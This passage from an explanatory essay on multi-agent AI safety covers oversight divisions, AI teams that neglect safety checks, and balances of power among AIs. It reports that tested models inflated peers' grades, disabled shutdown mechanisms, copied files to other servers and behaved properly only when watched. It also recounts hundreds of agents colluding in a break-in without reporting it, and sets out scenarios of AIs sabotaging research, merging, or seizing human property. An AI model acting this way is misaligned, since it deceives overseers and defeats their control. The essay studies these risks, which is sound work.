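Now suppose one AI decides for the first three factories and another for the last three, and two factories in each group can reach any given lake. Either AI can protect the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three. The fish die only if both AIs fail to do this, so the process has two-oversight and is safe from a single rogue AI.

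To guard against k colluding agents, a process needs (k + 1)-oversight. At least one of the agents responsible for any harm is then not colluding and could have prevented the harm by itself. With three-oversight, for instance, two colluding agents cannot cause a harm if every other agent prevents harm whenever it can.

More agents do not necessarily make a process safer. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions gives k-oversight, then some division among only k agents does too. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds such a division if one exists. In a smaller version with three factories, for example, where two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, no division gives two-oversight.

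This approach avoids some of the difficulties of punishment, because nobody has to identify an offender afterwards or penalise it. But it guarantees only that agents could prevent a harm. They still have to recognise the danger and care enough to act. Two copies of one model count as two agents, although they may well make the same mistake. The result also depends on each agent keeping control of its own decisions. An AI that could seize the other AI's factories would undo two-oversight, however carefully the designers had divided the decisions.

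### Teams in which nobody checks

AI agents do not always prevent harm when they could, even when none of them is trying to cause it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers on the same jobs, with every agent running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

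The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients were cases, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The gap did not always grow with capability. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

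Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it put patients at risk, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after allowing for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, consistently accounting for part of the gap with only one model.

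Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis job with the two most capable models.

The most effective approach was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. With all five models, this brought teams on the sepsis job back to about the level of single agents. The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix it. The written requirements did not change how often teams tested, and probably helped by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

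All the agents in these experiments were Claude models with a common goal, and none was hiding anything. Peer enforcement would be harder against an agent that was hiding something. Using a safety lead is also only partly peer enforcement, because a manager had to appoint the lead and the other agents had to accept its authority. AIs with no one above them would first have to agree on which of them should be the lead.

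### Would one AI report another?

An agent that notices a problem might not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing a job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one, a model had to grade another model's answers, which were so bad that an honest score would get the other model removed. In another, the grader could also edit the file that controlled whether the shutdown went ahead.

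All eight models sometimes protected each other without being asked to. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms, and copied the other model's files to a different server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. Rates varied widely, reaching as high as 99 per cent. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools for running coding agents.

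According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps something like "AI solidarity". *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication posted on LessWrong, put a human employee in the other model's place, so that a low score would get the person fired. Across four models, the graders protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This result fits a general aversion to harming others better than it fits AI solidarity.

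The replication confirmed the main effect in five models, though not always its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In one model family, larger models generally protected others less than smaller ones did, so the problem might shrink as models improve. The model being graded had only done its job badly, and a grader might be less lenient towards one that had stolen something or deceived people.

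One finding is that models protected a peer more when their records showed that the two had worked well together. If the relationships that are supposed to keep agents honest also make them reluctant to report one another, AIs that cooperate well among themselves could be poor at monitoring one another on people's behalf.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, many AI agents had the opportunity to stop or report a serious breach. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and carried out part of the investigation at OpenAI's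 offices.

The total of 700 understates how readily the agents joined, because many of those that did not take part had stopped running before the break-in began or never overlapped with it for long. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part.

Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It took the other agents' conduct as a reason to join in rather than as a breach.

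METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting people and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to contact anyone, and some raised their concerns with the other agents instead. METR searched with AI classifiers, so it may have missed a few cases, but reporting was clearly very rare.

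In one exception, an agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. In another, an agent asked the group for permission to email a researcher outside OpenAI, but dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be manipulative. The objection worked without any threat of punishment, even though both agents were probably involved in the wider break-in.

The agents shared their discoveries freely, and some gave up their own chance of success to learn something useful to the rest of the group. METR saw no sign of free riding. The free-rider problem may therefore be less of an obstacle for AIs than for self-interested people. But the group's common purpose was to cheat on the test, so its cooperation worked against the overseers.

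This was one incident, and it involved closely related models, many of which had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Nobody had told them to police one another or given them an easy way to report problems, though developers could do both. But anyone who expects AIs to enforce rules on each other without such preparation has to explain why more than a thousand agents almost never did.

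### An offender that no peer can match

Even willing peers may fail if the offender is much stronger than any of them. It could hide a breach, make a rival look guilty, or buy some peers' silence with a share of what it took. If it can also protect what it owns, σ falls along with q. In the example where aligned variants leave people a tenth of their resources, peers that caught every breach would still fail if they could remove less than a tenth of the offender's resources.

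In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 12 units more than under full cooperation. To cancel that gain, the others have to take 12 units from the player, and their cost depends on how much each unit they spend on punishment takes away.

| Loss to the offender for each unit spent | Units the other three must spend |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
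| 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 120 |

When one player stops contributing, the other three each lose 8 units a round, or 24 in total. At 0.5, punishing the offender costs the three as much as they would gain from one round of restored cooperation. At 0.1, it costs more than the 72 units they have left.

The table also leaves out retaliation. An offender with overwhelming capability could retaliate against the first peer to punish it, and each of the others would then do better to stay on good terms with it. Refusing to trade with the offender might not deter it, because it might no longer need the trade. Peers could do more damage by acting together, but only if they were collectively stronger than the offender and each could count on the others to join in.

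## Spreading power so that no agent can defeat the rest

An agent that could defeat any one of its peers may still lose to several of them at once. This gives it a reason to keep cooperating even if it cares about nobody else, as long as the others are stronger together than it is, can act before it outgrows them, and each expect enough of the rest to join in.

Agents can have the strength and still lack that expectation. The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can take from one group and leave the other alone. The ruler fails if both groups resist, but if only one does, it loses its property anyway and is worse off for having resisted.

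Suppose the ruler tries to take 3 from one of two groups, and each group loses 1 if it resists. If both resist, the victims lose 1 instead of 3. But the other group would lose 1 and gain nothing, so it stays out. The victims foresee this and give in. The ruler can also give the other group a share of the 3 to make sure of its support.

Repeated dealing can give the second group a reason to help. If it expects to lose 3 in every later period after letting one theft pass, helping is worthwhile when 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires a δ of only 0.25. The groups still have to agree on what counts as a theft, and citizens often disagree about where a government's powers should end. Weingast thought that constitutions and political pacts help by fixing limits that both groups will defend. For AIs, the limit might be a maximum share of the world's computing power, although an AI could stay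 under it and still pull ahead by using its share more efficiently.

### How long a balance lasts

If five agents start with equal power and one gains 10 per cent on each of the others every month, after t months it has 1.1ᵗ times the power of each rival. It has more power than the other four combined once 1.1ᵗ is greater than 4, which takes about 14.5 months (ln 4/ln 1.1). If it gains 50 per cent a month, it needs only about 3.4 months.

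The coalition weakens well before that. The table shows how many rivals must join as the leader grows, and how likely enough are to join if each does so independently with 90% probability.

| Leader's power compared with each rival's | Ends at month (10% a month) | Ends at month (50% a month) | Rivals needed | Chance that enough join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 times | 7.3 | 1.7 | 2 | 99.6% |
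| 2 to 3 times | 11.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 to 4 times | 14.5 | 3.4 | 4 | 66% |

In the last stage, the leader only has to keep one rival from joining the challenge, by threatening or bribing it. Each rival also has less reason to join as success becomes less likely, because a failed challenge leaves it facing a stronger enemy.

If the rivals take three months to notice the danger and agree on a response, they have to start by month 11.5 at the slower rate. At the faster rate they have to start within two weeks, when the leader is only 19 per cent ahead of each of them and may look like an ordinary successful competitor. Adding rivals does not delay the leader much. With 99 rivals instead of four, the leader needs about 48 months at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, which is little more than three times as long for 25 times as many rivals.

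The example leaves out several things that could change the result, including that defence may be easier than attack. If an attacker needs three times the defender's power, the leader cannot defeat the others until month 26 at the slower rate. But the coalition also needs three times the leader's power to bring it down, and it loses that advantage after only three months. For almost two years after that, neither side can defeat the other, so the rivals are safe but cannot use the threat of defeat to make the leader keep its other promises.

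Rivals might also steal or copy the leader's methods. If they copy every improvement six months late, the leader at the slower rate never gets beyond about 1.8 times the power of each rival, and the balance holds. At the faster rate, the same delay lets the leader reach 11 times. All five may also depend on the same chips or electricity. A supplier could then slow the leader down, but a leader that seized the supplier could stop everyone else.

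### Why several AIs might be safer than one

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future is more likely to contain one dominant superintelligence or several, and which would be safer for people. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share human values. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five AIs and 88 per cent with twenty. Having one such AI among five does not guarantee safety, since the other four may combine against it.

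They also suggest that people could keep some influence as a junior member of a coalition, as small states do. That influence might be slight. If people had a fifth of a rival AI's power, adding them to the coalition of four would delay the leader by about two weeks at the slower rate of growth. Their share would also shrink if, as Mohseni argues, people lose leverage as AI becomes more capable.

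Whether several AIs survive depends, in their basic model, on a race between attack and defence. The first AI needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If one AI's attack takes 30 days, and a second AI starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to build a defence, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI starts 60 days later, the attack is over before the second AI can begin its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the attacker may well have the advantage at first, because it needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Heavy investment in finding and repairing flaws could shift the advantage to the defender.

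An AI that could win might still not attack if failing would leave it much worse off than keeping the peace. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. Against one rival that it has an 80 per cent chance of defeating, it attacks. Against four such rivals, its chance of defeating them all is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so it keeps the peace. If a failed attack left it no worse off than peace, it would attack however small its chance of victory.

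Having more rivals helps only if they have different weaknesses. If all four run on similar software and one method works against all of them, the chance of victory stays at 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that a more varied population of AIs might be harder to conquer but would also be harder to align by a single method. Similarly, having more AI projects shortens the leader's head start but makes it harder for people to agree not to build such AIs at all.

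Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recommend keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead of its rivals, since an AI that may be behind has more reason to put effort into defence. But this uncertainty would hinder a coalition, because rivals who cannot tell which AI is ahead do not know whom to stop. The recommendation also conflicts with the theory of war that Goldstein applied to humans and AIs, in which disagreement about who would win is a cause of fighting. The two positions are consistent only because the model rules out bargaining. If AIs can strike deals and keep them, knowing one another's strength helps them agree on terms.

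### Deterrence between states

A balance of power would be easier to maintain if one rival could stop the leader without anyone's help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already do this to one another's AI projects. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project.

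They could start by spying and then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying a large data centre would protect it from missiles, but building it would take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get in.

This arrangement avoids much of Weingast's problem, because the saboteur does not need anyone else to join in and its own survival is at stake. It still has to know what its rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to state in advance which projects would provoke an attack and what kind, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union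 agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Peace depends on the weaker side's ability to do damage, so a good enough defence would end it.

Speed is a greater threat to the arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that discovered the project two months late would have missed twenty months of progress.

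Deterrence of this kind restrains states before they have built an overwhelmingly capable AI, but it would do much less to restrain the AI itself. An AI that had copied itself to many places would be much harder to sabotage than a data centre, which is a large building in a known place. It also might not care about the cities and power stations that states could threaten.

### Rules for a population of agents

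Counting AIs may give a false picture of how power is distributed among them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork" intelligence, in which many limited agents together can do everything a person can, although none can alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find the documents, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth combine the results. If such a group worked together closely enough, it could act as a single powerful agent without any of its members looking dangerous.

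Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose putting such agents in a controlled market. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would deposit property, and it would forfeit the deposit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Overseers would look for clusters of agents that were turning into a single powerful group, and limit how much computing power any agent, owner or group could accumulate. The market would automatically slow or stop trading if activity surged.

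These limits could preserve a balance while all the agents are still weak enough to stop. But they need an enforcer, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that powerful people or the patchwork intelligence itself might capture the central system and turn it against its purpose. The market keeps any group of agents from surpassing the enforcer without limiting the enforcer's own power.

People who control AIs pose a similar problem. An AI that always does what its operator wants gives that operator whatever power the AI has. Several obedient AIs could divide power among different operators, but each could still use an AI to rule the people below them. Even if the first operators were benevolent, their successors might not be.

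A more radical proposal is for democracies to build AIs that refuse to serve any particular person. People would live in symbiosis with these AIs across generations. Universities and constitutional courts are a rough comparison, because their norms help them resist control by powerful people. AIs with similar norms might advance research and support people's welfare while refusing to help a would-be dictator.

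Such an AI would have to be able to resist its operators, but then it could also resist people trying to correct a mistake in its values. A court can defy a president partly because other officials obey its rulings, and those officials could stop obeying if the court abused its position. People would have no comparable check on a symbiotic AI that had grown far stronger than they were. The arrangement would then depend on the AI's alignment rather than on a balance of power.

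### How a balance breaks down

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world completely. In one of his examples, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, one project is six months ahead of the next. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement.

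In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, by contrast, how fast the AIs improve makes no difference. Only the lag and the times needed for attack and defence matter. But the model assumes that the relative strength of the two sides doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the speed of improvement could matter without that assumption. Bostrom's view seems more plausible, since a much more capable AI would presumably need less time to prepare an attack.

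The blog Planned Obsolescence similarly argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but that the same gap would give the leader a much larger advantage if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Suppose five companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead of the other four. If their AIs gain 10 per cent in power each month, the leader has 1.33 times the power of each rival. At 60 per cent a month, it has 4.1 times the power of each, enough to outweigh the other four together, although its lead is still three months. Governments could try to keep several companies level, but a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

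A balance of power can also fail if the agents stop opposing one another. Planned Obsolescence describes a future where the American and Chinese militaries both depend on AI. If neither AI is aligned, each government stands in the way of its own AI, so the two AIs might cooperate to disempower both governments even if they want different things. Training the AIs in similar ways could make this more likely by giving them similar reasons to undermine human control.

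Mutual suspicion can protect a balance of power, but agents that merge could upset it. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied such balances in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three survive. If the two could merge, the weaker one might no longer have this reason to refuse.

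Human allies remain separate and can turn on each other, but two AIs might build a single successor that pursued both their goals. The agents with powers of 3 and 4 would become one agent with a power of 7, which could defeat the agent with 5. If AIs can merge in a way that both trust, the weaker partner would not have to fear betrayal by the stronger. That fear keeps some human alliances from forming, but it would not protect the agents left out of a merger.

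### Would AIs stop a stronger AI from arising?

AIs might preserve a balance themselves because a much stronger AI would threaten them as well as people. The economist Joshua Gans models this idea formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), using a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has and agents cannot form coalitions. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power to take anything. It would like more resources, but Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on separate, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in doing so.

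The paperclip maker then has the same problem as its human owner. An AI built to accumulate power would use everything it could get for that purpose, including the paperclip maker's own resources, leaving nothing to make paperclips with. The paperclip maker therefore never switches on such an AI. It does switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they have no power to take its resources.

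Gans considers giving the power-seeking AI the goal of handing over what it takes. That AI could never be certain that it had finished, so it might go on accumulating power and refuse to switch itself off. A more serious objection is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent. If it could become more powerful and keep its original goals, it would have no reason to hold back. Gans leaves open whether it could. The result therefore depends on how AIs improve, which economic theory cannot settle.

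In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion without assuming separate, specialised AIs. He argues that even an AI that retrained itself might end up with different goals. An AI rewarded in training for making paperclips can end up caring about something that accompanied success, such as bending metal. An improved version might find that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The original would then see its successor as a rival for metal. Exact copies would keep the same goals, but they could still compete if each cared only about the metal it bent itself.

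What an AI does next depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, to improve itself, and to align an improved version with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks AIs will most likely recognise the danger first, learn to improve themselves second and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

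An individual AI might still improve itself out of fear that others will do so first. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because there may be few of them at first and they may be able to read one another's code. They might also stop people from building stronger AIs, by adding errors to researchers' code or damaging their hardware. Salib presents this as a way for AIs to save people from themselves. But AIs that could secretly sabotage research could also prevent their overseers from replacing them with safer models.

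The condition in Salib's prediction matters a lot, because AIs have not had much say so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their performance remains uneven, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed about three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run models. Fortune (2026) reported that, in earlier results from the company, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities.

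These figures show that AIs able to explain the danger of a more capable successor can still help to build one when people ask them to. This does not refute Salib's prediction, which was about what AIs would do if the choice were theirs. Salib accepted that people might push AI past human level themselves and lose the benefit of any pause. The figures also complicate Gans's distinction between harmless research AIs and dangerous power-seeking ones, because the research here is about making AI more capable.

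### When many agents share a resource

Even agents that want to cooperate may do it badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate AI. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models. In every scenario, the users wanted more of a shared resource than was available, but sensible compromises were possible.

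In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a budget for overnight AI jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. Some models also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs several times per run without those agents' consent. In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel. One user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent saw it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

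These failures affect whether a coalition would act together and in time. Adding members increases its potential power, but that doesn't help if most of them wait for someone else to move. The table of five agents uses an assumed 90% chance that each rival joins. At the one-in-ten participation rate of the largest Sonnet 5 teams, all four rivals would join only once in 10,000 attempts.

That comparison is too pessimistic, since an agent facing its own destruction has a stronger reason to act than one sharing a budget. Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between services, and they coordinated worse when they all received the same random number than when they received different ones. Similar agents are therefore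 bad at dividing up a job, but they might do better when everyone has to act at once. If four rivals each joined nine times in ten and chose independently, all four would join 66 per cent of the time. If they always made the same choice, all four would join 90 per cent of the time and none would join the other 10 per cent.

*Worse Together* did not test whether distributed power keeps anyone safe. No agent was much stronger than the others or tried to take control, and the single agent had no goals that conflicted with its users' goals. The reason to distribute power is that a single agent might have such goals. With the Opus 5 figures, suppose one agent for everyone achieves 64 if it is trustworthy and does damage worth 1,000 if it is not, while separate agents achieve 30 either way. Separate agents are then better if the chance that the single agent is untrustworthy exceeds about 3 per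 cent.

Some of the loss was also avoidable. In the budget setting, adding an agent to lead the Claude teams improved their results at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. In a third setting, four agents had to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. In a clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. As in Weingast's account of constitutions, agents that knew the same rule could coordinate without putting one of them in charge. But people supplied the rule in these experiments, and no agent was powerful enough to overrule them.

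## Whether rules kept among powerful agents would protect weaker ones

Even if strong AIs keep stable rules among themselves, honouring their bargains, respecting one another's property and acting together against any AI that cheats, those rules might not protect humans. Hume thought that people could be perfectly just to each other and still owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them, and humans could end up in the position of those creatures.

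### Law in place of shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared the arrival of very capable robots to having to move abroad. Someone choosing a new country would want cheap goods and laws that limited theft and violence, and would care much less how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once they are vastly more capable, he compares people to retirees choosing a country, who have few skills to offer and mostly need their neighbours to respect what they own. If robots use the same law with people as with each other, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable but not central place in a very rich universe.

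Laws are also easier to check than values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post that partly supports Hanson, points out that it is hard to judge whether a cleverer agent's choices serve given values, because that would mean redoing all its calculations. It is much easier to find out whether the agent broke a simple rule. The post limits this claim to worlds where no single AI outgrows the rest of society. If one does, its values probably matter most.

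The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, has a grander version of the same hope. Its chapter *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that combines the knowledge of many people and institutions, increasingly through voluntary exchanges that leave each side better off by its own standards. AIs would join this order, and an AI's wish for more resources would do no harm if it could get them only by trading. The chapter's model is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another so that none can rule alone. The institute accepts that the order could break down if one participant grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined.

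That condition keeps the AIs from robbing each other. It does not ensure that they count people among those whose consent they need.

### Hens, mice and orangutans

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they would not, because AIs could take human property and still trust each other. In the same way, nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief.

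AIs might not need to judge one another by past conduct. The supplement predicts that they could instead inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build a successor they both trust, and that people could not safely take part in any of these.

The supplement also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which they make by running across a board marked with options. It predicts that humans would end up with nearly all the real power, although nobody could say when or under what new laws. The comparison somewhat understates people's ability to protect themselves, since people, unlike mice, can hire lawyers and complain. The outcome also depends on how much the mice own, because humans would gain far more by taking over a whole city than by taking a garden set aside for mice. Hanson's retirees might need only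 a similarly small share of the property.

The ability to talk and sign treaties has not always protected weaker parties. In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory on the African coast. No African ruler took part. Over the next three decades, the European powers mostly avoided fighting each other over Africa while they took nearly all of it. Africans could trade, work and negotiate, and many had signed treaties with Europeans, but the rules that Europeans kept among themselves did not protect them.

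Orangutans have suffered from human cooperation without anyone setting out to harm them. Farmers and companies cleared much of the orangutans' forest for oil palm, rubber and timber, destroying 60 per cent of key orangutan habitat in Sumatra between 1985 and 2007. Buyers and sellers of palm oil trade voluntarily, and both gain. Orangutans have skills that people lack, but they have nothing to sell that the plantations want.

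The Foresight Institute blames cruelty to animals on the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species, and thinks people still have time to build one with AIs. The blog Bayesian Investor replies that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. It also doubts that "voluntary" has a clear enough meaning. For example, computers give off heat, and a large enough population of AIs could make the Earth too hot for people without touching anyone's property. The AIs would presumably decide whether that counted as an involuntary interaction.

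### What people would add

This dispute is partly about how much people would contribute and partly about whether AIs would treat them as owners. To separate the two questions, suppose that two AIs produce 4 each alone, or 10 in total together. People produce 0 alone but add 0.1 to any group they join, so one AI and people produce 4.1, and all three parties produce 10.1.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide a joint product according to contribution. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and credit each with the increase in output when it joins. The increase depends on who is already there, so take the average over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. People come first in two of them and add 0, second in two and add 0.1, and last in two and add 0.1. Their share is

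(2 × 0 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1)/6 ≈ 0.067.

Each AI gets about 5.017, compared with 5 if the two AIs split 10 between themselves and left people out. Hard bargaining would not help people much, since the AIs can reject any division that gives people more than 0.1. If dealing with such slow partners used up more than 0.1, the AIs would do better without them.

Suppose people also own land that yields 3 per period to whoever holds it. If the AIs respect their ownership, people get 3.067. If the AIs take the land and exclude people, each AI gets 6.5 and people get nothing. People's cooperation adds 0.1 in both cases. The supplement's point about how little people would contribute concerns the 0.067, while Hanson's argument is about the 3 from the land. To defend his argument, Hanson needs a reason why each AI would give up about 1.5 per period to respect people's ownership.

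### The fear of being next

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another blog post responding to Hanson, offers a reason that does not depend on kindness. On this account, law works because a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who tries to recruit a majority to rob a minority risks being exposed and punished before the majority forms. If the robbery succeeds anyway, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has learned how to rob minorities. Many of them should expect to be in the next minority, so they have reason not to join the first robbery.

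Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep the peace partly because they will want to buy human labour. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi thinks that people could be safe even if they did no useful work and lived off their investments. Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US constitution and take it, which would bring each American outside Alaska about $3,000. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would then fear for their own property, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing.

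Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the economy needed. In an interview with Assadi, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objects that taking property from people who produced nothing would be different. It would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that did produce something.

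The example shows how likely an AI would have to be to lose everything because of the precedent before it did better to leave people alone. Let p be that chance if the AI helps to seize people's land, and let r be the income from the land. The AI's expected income from helping is (1 − p)(5 + r/2), and it does better to leave people alone if this is less than 5.017.

| Income from human property (r) | Each AI's gain from seizing it | Chance of being next that deters an AI |
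|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.98 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.48 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.7% |

When people own less, it takes less fear to deter powerful agents from seizing their property. A small human share of a huge economy would therefore be safer than a large share, as long as p is above zero.

With only two equal AIs, p may well be zero. Neither can rob the other, and a rule that excluded anyone who added less than 1 would remove people without threatening either AI. The precedent of excluding people matters only if some AIs could later be in the same position. Assadi imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. If the others exclude people, the A-grade AIs become the weakest agents left, so they have reason to object.

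Filan answers that AIs could draw the line just below the A-grade, by excluding only those who do no useful work. Assadi replies that the A-grade AIs will eventually become obsolete too, and will then want to live on their savings. This reply depends on AI progress continuing long after people have become obsolete, and on older AIs being unable to keep up. Filan suspects that upgrading an AI will be much easier than upgrading a person, since developers can design AIs to be upgradable.

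Even AIs that never expect to become obsolete might worry about how the others would react to a seizure of human property. In a case that Filan and Assadi discuss, the best AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker ones make up 40 per cent, and people do no work. If the best AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. If pay matched output and the weaker AIs demanded 5 per cent more, the best AIs would lose 2 per cent of total output, so the seizure would be worthwhile only if human property yielded more than that. Filan points out that the best AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might threaten to wreck the computers first.

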